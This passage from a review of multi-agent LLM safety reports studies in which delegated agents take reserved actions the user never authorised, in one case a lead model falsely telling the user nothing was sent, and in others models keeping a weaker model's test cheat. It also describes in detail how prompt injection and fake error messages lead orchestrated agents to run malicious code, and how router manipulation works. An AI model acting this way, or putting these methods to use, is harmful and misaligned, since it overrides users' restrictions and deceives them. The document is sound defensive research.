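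Dividing the unauthorized calls by all tool calls roughly corrects for the number of calls. The unauthorized share was 0.07 percent for single agents, 0.5 percent for one level of orchestrators, and 1.1 percent for both two and three levels. A call in a two-level hierarchy was therefore about fifteen times as likely to be unauthorized as a call by a single agent, a difference that the volume of calls can't explain. Adding a third level roughly doubled the unauthorized calls, but other calls increased by about the same proportion.

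The prompts also differed. The single agent's prompt included a reminder to stay within the user's request. Workers in the hierarchies had instructions to complete their part from end to end and use every relevant tool that the handoff implied, and orchestrators had instructions to fill any gaps with further tool calls before finishing. Peers had neither the reminder nor the instruction to use every relevant tool. Their low rate suggests that the reminder wasn't essential, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between peers and hierarchies comes from the structure and how much from the workers' instructions.

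The percentages are also unreliable as forecasts because each task ran once per condition, no user was available to answer questions, and the two OpenAI models ran with their reasoning turned off.

### Restrictions lost at the first handoff

Across all the undefended teams, including a mixed one, the judge found 3,950 constraint losses, 88.2 percent of them at the first handoff. The share fell from 88.1 percent in one-level hierarchies to 84.4 percent in two-level ones and 71.9 percent in three-level ones.

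The lead agent reads the user's own words, including "before any payment is initiated", but the agents it delegates to receive only the instructions it writes. Those instructions tend to describe the work to be done and leave out the restriction, and agents further down can't pass on what they never received. The counting method also increases the first handoff's share of losses, because the judge recorded only the earliest loss on each branch.

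The pattern also depends on the model. About three quarters of the located losses came from teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol, so the overall figure mostly reflects how Sol restates tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, 52.7 percent of losses occurred at the first handoff and 44.5 percent at the second.

It would be natural to conclude that hierarchies overstep because their handoffs lose the restriction. The numbers support this only in part. In three-level hierarchies running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23.0 percent of tasks had an unauthorized action, but the judge found constraint loss in only 1.0 percent. In at least 22 of those 23 points, then, an agent took a reserved action although the judge had found the restriction intact in the handoffs. GPT-5.4 Nano shows the same pattern less strongly, with 15.3 and 2.7 percent. The judge did miss some losses, but in a comparison with human labels it caught 83 percent of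 them, which is much too high a share to account for the gap. (The figures for Qwen and DeepSeek are harder to use, because their loss rates don't match the number of losses the paper locates. Qwen's rate implies about 55, and the paper lists 733.)

The earlier concept of constraint drift covers both kinds of failure. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) define it as a loss of operational force. A constraint has operational force if it is available when an agent acts, attached to the authority under which the agent acts, checkable against the action's effect, and possible to reconstruct afterwards. A restriction can therefore drift even when every message still contains its wording. By this definition, the Gemini runs show drift, even though MasDrift's judge recorded no loss. One of the paper's examples is a delegation in which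 permission to inspect files turns into permission to edit a production configuration.

Li and colleagues argue mainly from concepts and ran no experiment on delegated authority. They analyzed 4,979 recorded runs of a benchmark that tests whether agents leak private information. Filtering the final output reduced leaks there from 27.2 to 2.9 percent of runs, but messages between agents still leaked private information in 68.8 percent. This is good evidence that checking only final outputs misses internal leaks. MasDrift later measured unauthorized actions, which Li and colleagues had not done.

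Neither paper isolates the effect of a handoff's wording. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, come closer, because they kept the permissions fixed and varied only the handoff. In their tasks, a reviewing agent correctly notices that something, such as a missing security approval, blocks an action. Another model call writes the handoff, and an executing agent chooses what to do. When the handoff carried the block unchanged, the executing agent never requested the forbidden action. When the handoff left the unresolved approval for the next agent to deal with, the executing agent requested the action in 60.8 percent of runs. These handoffs often still mentioned the missing approval, in one example describing it as a formality that could follow later.

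The researchers then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding an explicit stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden requests fell from 85.2 percent to zero. In a separate comparison, the explicit stop alone cut the rate from 81.2 percent to zero, while the missing condition alone cut it only to 73.4 percent. For the vendor payments, this suggests that "Payment is blocked" would work much better in a handoff than "User approval is pending".

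The set-up partly explains the size of these effects. Sun and colleagues told the executing agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, so it was following instructions when it went ahead. An instruction to check for authorization lowered the rate to 1.6 percent without any repair to the damaged handoffs. That protects the action at hand, but any other agent that later uses the same handoff will still read the weakened version.

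### A strong lead with weaker workers

Subagents usually consume most of the tokens in a run, so Nous Research suggests using a frontier model for planning and an inexpensive one for the workers. Xu and colleagues tested such a team, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the leader and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano in every other position, including the intermediate orchestrators. The table gives averages over the four hierarchies and the four peer networks.

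| Team | Unauthorized actions, hierarchies | Constraint loss, hierarchies | Unauthorized actions, peers | Constraint loss, peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol throughout | 1.0% | 46.5% | 0.25% | 42.9% |
| Sol leads, Nano elsewhere | 24.9% | 50.9% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Nano throughout | 9.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

In hierarchies, the mixed team, with Sol as lead and Nano as workers, did far worse than either model alone. Sol as lead left the restriction out of its handoffs in about half of the tasks, but as a worker it rarely took a reserved action even when nobody had told it not to. Nano was less careful as a worker, though it almost always passed the restriction on when it was the lead.

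One run with a doctor's consultation note shows how this happens. The user wanted to sign the draft before it went back to the referring doctor. In a handoff of about 1,700 characters, Sol asked for a clear mark showing that the note needed a signature but did not prohibit sending it. An intermediate orchestrator running Nano then passed an empty message to its worker, which sent the note to the referring doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside records system. Two workers on the other branch did the same after their orchestrator, which had received the condition from Sol, also passed them an empty message.

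In another run, an intermediate orchestrator lost the instruction, not Sol. A school had requested a child's immunization record, and a nurse was to review it before anything went out. Sol included this requirement in its handoffs, but the intermediate orchestrator sent its two workers empty messages, and both sent the record to the school. On the other branch, the worker received the requirement, stopped at the draft and asked the user. Sol's final answer wrongly told the user that nothing had been sent.

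The benchmark's software may have contributed to the empty messages. It used whatever the sender had just written as the handoff, so an orchestrator that called the transfer tool without writing any text passed on nothing. Hermes has a separate field for the goal, which should make empty handoffs less likely. A long entry can still omit restrictions, as Sol's 1,700 characters did.

The constraint-loss figures for Sol warrant some caution. Nearly all the losses in all-Sol teams were near misses, and human raters who labelled a sample of runs for constraint loss disagreed mostly about near misses. The published percentages and token counts also indicate that the all-Sol teams ran 200 tasks per condition, not 600. Neither problem comes close to explaining the difference between 1.0 and 24.9 percent, which comes from a program's count of tool calls.

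A weak worker with a missing restriction doesn't always take an unauthorized action. In peer networks, the mixed team lost the restriction in 43.2 percent of tasks but took an unauthorized action in only 0.2 percent. Those networks made about 10 tool calls per task, compared with 78 in the mixed team's three-level hierarchy, and their agents weren't told to use every relevant tool. The benchmark didn't test the hierarchies without that instruction, so it can't show whether changing the workers' prompt would have been enough to prevent unauthorized actions.

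## Routers, cascades and votes

In a hierarchy, each agent does a different part of the task. In other systems, any of several models could produce a given reply or tool call, and a rule determines which model's output the system uses. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a 2026 survey, covers routing and cascading, two rules that developers adopt mostly to save money. Routing selects a model before it answers, and cascading queries models in turn until one gives a reliable response. Developers who care more about accuracy may collect several answers and take a vote, or use a judge model to choose.

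### Routers

A router has only the query to go on, because no answer exists yet. In the two-model version that Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, describe, a small program scores how demanding the query is and compares the score with a threshold τ:

```
score(query) <  τ   →  the weak model answers
score(query) >= τ   →  the strong model answers
```

The developer sets τ so that a chosen share of the expected queries, such as half, goes to the strong model.

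In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) prove that, for any number of models, the best router within an average budget picks the model with the highest q − λc, where q is the model's estimated quality on the query, c is its estimated cost, and λ is the weight the operator puts on cost. In one of their examples, model 1 costs 0.9, model 2 costs 1, and λ is 1. On mathematics, the estimated qualities are 0.8 and 0.5, so the models score −0.1 and −0.5 and the router picks model 1. On general queries, the estimated qualities are 0.8 and 0.9, so both models score −0.1. The optimal rule then picks at random, with odds that depend on the budget, so a random draw can determine which model writes a tool call.

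A router picks a model before that model writes a tool call, so the router can't block the call. If the shop's router sends the request about Dana's order to the cheap model and there is no gate, the cheap model's tool call is the binding output.

Routers are also not very good at finding the right model. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on more than 400,000 instances with 33 models. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely deployed commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), the best of 15 models answered 92.3 percent of questions correctly on a mix of standard benchmarks, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7 percent. Four real routers captured almost none of that difference. One of them, GPT-5-mini with a summary of each model's strengths, sent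 every query to the same top model. Chen's explanation is that a prompt contains little information about which model will be right when strong models disagree. An operator can still save money by sending easy questions to a cheap model, but these results give little reason to expect a router to spot the queries on which that model will make a harmful request.

### Manipulated routers

Anyone who writes part of the query can influence the router. Shafran and colleagues looked for short strings of tokens that raise the router's score for any query that follows them. Their search began with a row of exclamation marks, tried random replacements for one token at a time and kept the one that raised the score most. Telling the router to treat a query as complex worked poorly.

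When the attacker knew the router, the strings worked almost every time. On one set of open-ended questions, they moved every weak-model query to the strong model for three of four open-source routers, and 73 percent of them for the fourth. The same strings affected commercial services whose workings the researchers couldn't see. With Unify, 79 to 91 percent of the weak model's queries moved to GPT-4o, and the cost rose to about 1.7 times the original. With NotDiamond, only 15 to 21 percent moved. With OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every query to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost, and the rest had no effect. The tests date from around late 2024, so they may not describe these services today.

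For one router, a filter for unnatural text caught 97 percent of the manipulated queries with 3 percent false alarms. When the researchers changed the search to prefer natural-looking strings, the same filter caught none. As another defence, they suggest looking for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often.

These attacks cost the operator money but gave the user a better model. *RerouteGuard* (2026) points out that an attacker could also steer a query to a weaker model or one with fewer safeguards. That seems the more serious risk in a system that takes actions, because an attacker who can't get the strong model to request a payment could try the weak one. A gate after both models would limit the damage, since it applies whichever model the router picked.

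### Safety classifiers that redirect requests

Some deployed systems route requests between models for safety. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request, and developers can have declined requests retried on another model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes sending flagged biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which can't help a malicious user as much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a similar classifier for cybersecurity, which sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Harmless requests can trigger the switch too. On its support site, Anthropic tells people who do routine security work with Fable to expect high fallback rates.

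The model that wrote a tool call may therefore not be the one the developer requested. The response names the model that produced it, and a marker shows where the output switches from one model to another. After a switch, however, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses still name the model but carry no marker, because no model declined a request. A developer who logs only the requested model would attribute those tool calls to the wrong one.

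A classifier can also decline a response partway through, after the first model has written a tool call. A harness that runs each tool call as soon as it arrives could therefore send an email before the classifier declines the response. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output of a refused request. If a fallback model takes over, they should continue the conversation without any earlier calls to their own tools, but keep calls that have already returned a result from Anthropic's servers. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so subagents started that way need their own setting.

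### Cascades that release an answer

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, introduced the cascade for commercial language models. After each answer, a scoring function estimates how reliable it is:

```
score(query, answer) >= τ   →  release the answer
score(query, answer) <  τ   →  ask the next model
```

In one case study, the system read financial headlines and predicted whether the price of gold would rise or fall. It sent each headline to GPT-J first and accepted the answer if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-L, with a threshold of 0.37. If neither answer scored high enough, it used GPT-4's answer without scoring it. The cascade cost 80 percent less than GPT-4 alone and was about 1.5 points more accurate, partly because the cheaper models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that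 the better-known saving of 98 percent comes from a different setting of the same system.

When the cascade releases a cheap answer, the scoring rule's acceptance is the output that takes effect. Acceptance doesn't mean that the answer is probably right. FrugalGPT's thresholds maximise average accuracy within a budget, so one of them can be as low as 0.37. In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a cheap model has given a long answer with 30 percent confidence, and the next model would probably do better (an estimated quality of 0.6) but costs twice as much. With λ, the weight given to cost, at 0.1, the cascade continues. With λ at 1, it stops and returns the first answer, despite the 30 percent confidence, because the expected improvement isn't worth the extra cost. That may be sensible for classifying headlines, but less so for deciding on a refund.

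Suppose a share *a* of the cheap answers passes the check. If *e*₁ is the error rate among those answers and *e*₂ is the strong model's error rate on the rest, a two-model cascade has:

```
average cost  = cheap model + check + (1 − a) × strong model
average error = a × e₁ + (1 − a) × e₂
```

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 1,000 replies. The check passes 800, of which 4 percent are wrong, and the other 200 go to a stronger model that gets 2 percent wrong. That makes 32 + 4 = 36 errors, 32 of them in replies that never reached the stronger model. Replacing the stronger model with a perfect one would remove only four errors, while halving the error rate among the replies that pass would remove sixteen.

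If a cheap reply and its check together cost 1 cent, a strong reply costs 20 cents, and 200 of 1,000 replies are redone, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 cents per reply. A higher threshold that passed only 600 cheap replies would raise the average to 9 cents. Whether the extra spending reduces errors depends on how well the score separates wrong replies from right ones. If wrong replies score no lower, most of the 200 additional replies redone will already have been right.

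Dekoninck and colleagues likewise find that the quality of the scoring matters most. When they had to estimate quality from the models' own token probabilities, even their best method, which can skip and reorder models, gained at most 1.2 points over the alternatives. Even a perfect check isn't enough if the rule that uses it is too simple. On a set of software repairs, they let the cascade run the real tests on each attempt, so the check was always right. With ten models, the ordinary threshold rule scored 38.5 on their combined measure of quality and cost, and their own cascade scored 53.2. With a pass-or-fail score, the threshold rule can only accept everything or keep making attempts until one passes. Their cascade also estimates whether the remaining models are worth trying.

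### Cascades of agents that act

If the shop's cheap model drafts a bad email and the check rejects it, the shop has wasted a fraction of a cent, but the rejection comes too late if the model is an agent that has already sent the email. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) notes that each action changes the state from which later decisions must proceed.

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is a cascade of this kind for agents that operate a computer's screen. A weak agent starts the task, and a score compares its internal activity with activity from its past successes and failures. The strong agent, Claude Opus 5, takes over immediately after the first action whose score crosses a threshold, so the flagged action has already run and the strong agent starts from whatever it left on the screen. After the switch, the weak model checks the strong agent every three steps. If the score is high, the harness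 discards the strong agent's pending action before it runs and has the strong agent decide again. With the best weak agent, LEASH completed 73.7 percent of tasks, compared with 72.9 percent for Opus 5 alone, and cost 19 percent less. The success rate doesn't measure what the flagged actions did along the way in tasks that ended correctly.

A stronger model doesn't reliably fix what a weaker one did wrong. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) had frontier models take over sessions in which a weaker model had already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test. The frontier models passed 81 percent of these takeovers, compared with 97 percent when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those the final code still contained the cheat. In many cases, the frontier model pointed out that the cheat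 was wrong but kept it anyway.

A safer design holds back the risky action until the stronger model has reviewed it. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecAgent, in which a small model works ahead and runs look-ups, but the harness holds its first action that would change anything. The large model reads the whole stretch of work and accepts it up to the first bad step. If it accepts everything, the held action runs, and the large model's verdict is the binding output. If it rejects a step, it substitutes one of its own, which runs without a second review. On simulated airline customer service, SpecAgent matched the large model's 86.0 percent success rate in less than half the time. On simulated retail service, it reached 87.7 percent, against the large model's 88.6. On long business workflows, it recovered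 only 44 percent of the difference between the small model and the large one.

SpecAgent assumes that a look-up leaves the world unchanged and that the harness can undo a wrong one by deleting it from the history. This is true of looking up an order in the shop's own database. It is less clearly true of a web search, because the query can send a customer's details to an outside server, and deleting the search from the history doesn't remove them from that server.

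*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives a stricter test for running a step before its check has finished. The step must have no side effects, produce a result that a corrected run would overwrite, or hold its effect in a buffer until the check passes. The shop's thirty-second mail queue would meet the last condition if the harness could remove a message in time. A tool that immediately sends an email or charges a card meets none of these conditions, and the paper rules out running it early however large the expected saving. *SPECMEM* (2026) applies a similar rule through a flag in each tool's description that marks whether the tool is safe to run early. Calls to tools not marked safe must wait. *AOSpec* (2026) instead runs the guessed action in an isolated copy of the environment. It keeps the result only if the main agent then chooses exactly the same action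 and the original environment hasn't changed.

The ordinary cascade also uses one threshold for every action, though some actions can do much more harm than others. *CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability that a step is wrong by the severity of its consequences. Suppose the shop's cheap model has a 4 percent chance of being wrong and a second opinion costs 2 cents. If an error would cost 10 cents, the expected loss is only 0.4 cents and the second opinion isn't worth buying. For a mistaken refund of 50 dollars, the expected loss is 2 dollars, so the second opinion is worth its price. CASEL treats reversibility separately, so an irreversible action never qualifies for a trial run in a sandbox, however small its estimated risk.

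### Speculative decoding

Many AI services use two models even when the user has chosen only one. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large target model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than writing them one by one. The check accepts a token with probability min(1, p/d), where p and d are the probabilities that the target and draft models give it. At the first rejection, the system discards the remaining draft tokens and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the target model did. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the output then follows the target model's probabilities exactly.

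Suppose the next word in Dana's email is either "Friday" or "Monday". The draft model gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and the target model gives them 50 and 50. The draft model proposes "Friday" 80 percent of the time, and the check accepts it with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so "Friday" comes out 50 percent of the time. Every rejection becomes "Monday", so "Monday" comes out the other 50 percent of the time. These are the target model's probabilities, so the draft model has no effect on the odds, even when the word it proposed is used.

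This guarantee depends on how the system draws the replacement. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a widely used shortcut that draws it from the target model's ordinary probabilities. In the example, 30 percent of drafts are rejected, and the shortcut would replace half of those with "Friday" again. "Friday" would then come out 65 percent of the time, a shift of 15 percentage points due to the small model. With either method, the process ends before a complete tool call exists, so rejected tokens have no side effects and any gate works as usual.

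### Votes

Suppose three models vote on a refund and the system issues it if at least two approve. The tally's result is the binding output, and one model's vote changes it only when the other two split. If each of the other two approves independently with probability 0.9, they split in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of cases. In the remaining 82 percent, the third model's vote doesn't affect the result. When all three approve a bad refund, replacing any one of them with a perfect model would not stop it.

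The number of approvals required changes this a lot. In the table, each model independently approves 90 percent of good actions and 10 percent of bad ones.

| Approvals required | One model's vote is decisive (good actions) | Good actions refused | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 18% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 81% | 27.1% | 0.1% |

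The last column is optimistic because it does not account for the correlated errors that Kohli measured. At that level of correlation, the other two models would disagree about a good action in only 11 percent of cases. The majority rule would let through at least 4.5 percent of bad actions, and the unanimous rule could let through as many as 4.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

The exact figures depend on how often all three models fail together, which the correlation between pairs doesn't determine. Chen proves this in general. All 67 models in Chen's study failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while an estimate from the pairwise correlations was 2.3 percent. No router, cascade or vote that returns one of the models' answers can be right on those problems, though a gate can refuse every answer.

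In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured the problem on approve-or-reject decisions. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, solutions to mathematics problems, programs and answers to questions were correct. Asking the same model three times was nearly useless, because its votes were almost identical. Models from different families did better, but an underlying correlation of about 0.6 remained between them. In their simplest model, the error rate of a majority vote approaches a floor as the committee grows:

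```
floor = Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )
```

Here p is each model's accuracy, ρ is the underlying correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of models would cut the error rate only from 20 percent to the floor of about 14 percent.

A vote can be less accurate than one of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

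Li and Hai's most useful result for designers is that choosing the number of required approvals according to the relative harm of wrong approvals and wrong refusals cut the average loss on their scale from 60.3 under simple majority to 52.5. Accounting for correlation as well lowered it only to 50.8. A shop that knows a bad refund costs it five times as much as a delayed one can therefore get most of the benefit without measuring any correlations. In their theory, unanimous approval can also be weaker evidence than it appears if models agree more closely on bad proposals than on good ones.

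Votes offer some protection against manipulated text. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority verdict stays correct if more than half of the models still give the correct verdict on the altered input. With three models, an attacker therefore has to fool at least two. This is much easier if all three are copies of one model, since text that fools one will probably fool the others.

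### Judge models

A judge model reads several candidate answers and picks one. If the candidates are tool calls and no gate follows, the judge's choice takes effect, so a single model again determines what happens. The judge may make the same mistakes as the models that wrote the candidates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate most strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which are the models a company is most likely to combine.

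*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning behind each answer instead of counting how many models gave it. That helps when one candidate has sound reasoning and the others don't, but it helps less when they all lack the same fact. If three models draft Dana's email without the order record and all three write "Friday", a judge without the record can't find out that the order will arrive on Monday. A reviewer model can refuse a request outright, but unless a judge's instructions let it reject every candidate, it will choose one of the three emails, and Dana will get the wrong date.

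## How untrusted text comes to be acted on

Dana's wrong delivery date was an honest mistake, but an attacker can use the same chain of components just by writing something that one of them will read. A single agent is plainly at risk because the model that reads a hostile web page also has the tools. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that hostile text can also reach the agent that runs commands in a team of agents, even when that agent never opens a web page and the agent that reads web pages can't run commands.

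### From a file to a command

In the simplest example, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file, such as a saved email attachment. An attacker wrote the file, which begins with a fake error message saying the file can be read only by running it as a program. The rest is a program that gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

| Component | What it received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
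| Reading agent | The file, with its imitation error message | Passed the error on to the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | A report from its own agent that reading had failed | Told the code-running agent to run the file |
| Code-running agent | An instruction from its orchestrator | Ran the file |

The reading agent relayed the text accurately. The orchestrator looked for another way to finish the task, as orchestrators are designed to do, and the code-running agent followed the orchestrator's instructions. With no gate, the code-running agent's tool call is the output that takes effect, although the idea of running code came from the file.

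Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, the content that agents return, from metadata, the status reports and error messages that an orchestrator uses to choose the next step. Both reach the orchestrator as ordinary text, so the format does not show whether an error message is part of a file's contents or a report about the file.

### Success rates in 2025

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents: AutoGen (with three of its orchestrators), Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the main web attack, a page led the system to download a malicious file and then open or run it. The table shows how often the malicious code would have run, because the researchers had altered the code-running agent to stop and record the attempt instead. Each figure covers about 60 runs. The Gemini models didn't work with Crew AI.

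| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Prompt injections from earlier research, which try to take over the agent that reads them, worked in at most 1 percent of runs on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but the Gemini models did in 37 and 41 percent of runs. Only the OpenAI results therefore show an attack succeeding against models that would otherwise have resisted.

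Making individual agents resist malicious instructions didn't help much because the attack never required an agent to do something that looked wrong given what it could see. A reading agent trained to ignore instructions in a file can still report that the file produced an error, and a code-running agent trained to refuse malicious requests receives what looks like a routine step from its orchestrator.

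An agent's refusal didn't always stop malicious code from running. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should run it, and the code-running agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings inside the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered its execution.

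Success rates also depended on how the attack arrived. With GPT-4o, 90 percent of web attacks on MetaGPT succeeded, but only 8 percent of those in a local file did. Local-file attacks on AutoGen's orchestrators succeeded 87 to 97 percent of the time. Results from one type of attack are therefore a poor basis for ranking frameworks. The tests used models from 2024 and kept the frameworks close to their default settings.

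### The confused deputy

Triedman and colleagues classify the attack as a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate rights uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the system's billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

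A permission check that covers only the caller will miss this. The compiler had the right to write to the directory, just as an orchestrator has the right to instruct its code-running agent. The author of a web page has no right to instruct that agent, but the check doesn't cover the author.

Signed messages have the same limitation. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Signing the messages between agents, with a record of their origin, reduced the success of attacks on those messages from 31 to 2.8 percent. Attacks through tool outputs stayed at 43 percent. Hostile text in a tool's output arrives before any agent has signed anything, and an agent that repeats it will sign with a genuine key. (For each attack, the researchers reported the worst result among three older models, so the rates are on the high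 side.)

Models may also be less careful with requests from other agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious program when a peer agent asked it to. The paper suggests that models apply different security rules to agents than to people.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) isolated the problem by protecting every agent individually with CaMeL, a design that splits an agent into two models. A planning model receives only the user's instruction and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may call. A second model processes whatever the tools return but can't call any tools. Hostile text in a tool's output therefore can't add a step to the plan.

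They built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent this way, with GPT-5.2 as the model throughout. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and the database contained a hostile instruction. The attack then proceeded as follows:

1. The database agent fetched the records. Its plan was the same as it would have been without the attack.
2. The orchestrator, whose plan was also unchanged, had the records summarised and put the summary into its message to the notification agent.
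3. The notification agent treated that message as its user's instruction, so its planning model read the hostile text as part of the request. It added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for cases where text that one agent handles as untrusted data reaches the next agent as a trusted instruction. They also prove that in any hierarchy where agents can put returned text into their instructions to other agents, and at least one tool returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text influence what an agent plans to do. The proof doesn't show how common such requests are.

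### Newer models

The same researchers adapted AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection for single agents, to teams with an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded in 36.1 percent of runs with GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in 1.5 percent with Claude Fable 5 and in none with GPT-5.5.

Strong recent models resist these attacks much better. Fable's figure is harder to interpret because the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it associated the setting with security tests. Low capability can also look like resistance. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an attack success rate of 2.1 percent, but it completed only 27.8 percent of ordinary tasks, so it may have been bad at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

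Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero as immunity, since people who adapt their attacks to a model succeed more often than a benchmark's fixed attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by researchers from Gray Swan AI, Meta and elsewhere, reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. They succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

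An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt independently has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, but a public web page or inbox gives an attacker many tries.

Neither result shows how current models would respond to a false error report, which targets how the orchestrator handles failures. A model could be very good at ignoring instructions in a web page and still try to work around an error that its own subagent appears to have reported.

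### How the arrangement of agents matters

Hagag and colleagues varied the arrangement of agents while keeping the tasks and the model fixed. Their attacker was a malicious user who openly asked for something harmful, so the results don't measure prompt injection, but they do show when the agent that acts can recognise what it is taking part in. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

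| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Orchestrator with one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| Four specialists in a fixed order | 16.0% | 42.5% |
| Four specialists as peers | 7.0% | 20.6% |

In the browser, each of the four specialists controlled one kind of action, such as clicking or filling in a field. A specialist told to click a button has little reason to refuse. Peers could see the whole goal, which probably explains why they refused more often. For coding, the most dangerous arrangement was a fixed sequence of design, coding, review and testing. A harmful request may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

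The problem did not show up on harmless browser tasks, of which GPT-4o completed 92.9 percent alone and 95.2 percent with two specialists. A developer who tested only for usefulness would therefore have preferred the system with specialists.

The model mattered more than the arrangement in two of the three settings. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2 percent of the coding ones under any arrangement. On desktop tasks, it completed five of 44 (11.4 percent) alone and seven (15.9 percent) with one executor, a difference of only two tasks.

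*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how an attack spreads between agents, assuming the attacker had already corrupted one agent's input, role description or messages. The study ran 1,356 cases on six multi-agent systems. With GPT-4o-mini on coding tasks, attempts to hijack the final answer always succeeded in MetaGPT and LLM Debate. They succeeded 48 percent of the time in AgentVerse and 20 percent in CAMEL, which is unrelated to the CaMeL design.

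AgentVerse and CAMEL have the same number of agents, so the count doesn't explain the gap. CAMEL also solved only 14 percent of the coding tasks without an attack, which makes its low rate much less impressive. Separately, An and colleagues kept the connections between agents fixed and changed only their role descriptions, and one attack went from almost always working to mostly failing. But An and colleagues tested only three older models, the largest of them GPT-4o, and scored final answers rather than actions.

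### Labels that redirect an orchestrator

An orchestrator chooses which subagent gets a job, and often which subagent's advice to follow. The harness typically shows it a label with each subagent's model name or tier, and an attacker may be able to fake that label. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) tested the effect of such labels. Each of its 1,890 tasks had four subagents, three that served the user and one with a harmful goal that the researchers had planted. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had chosen. The study covered 16 combinations of orchestrator model and harness, drawn from eight models and three harnesses.

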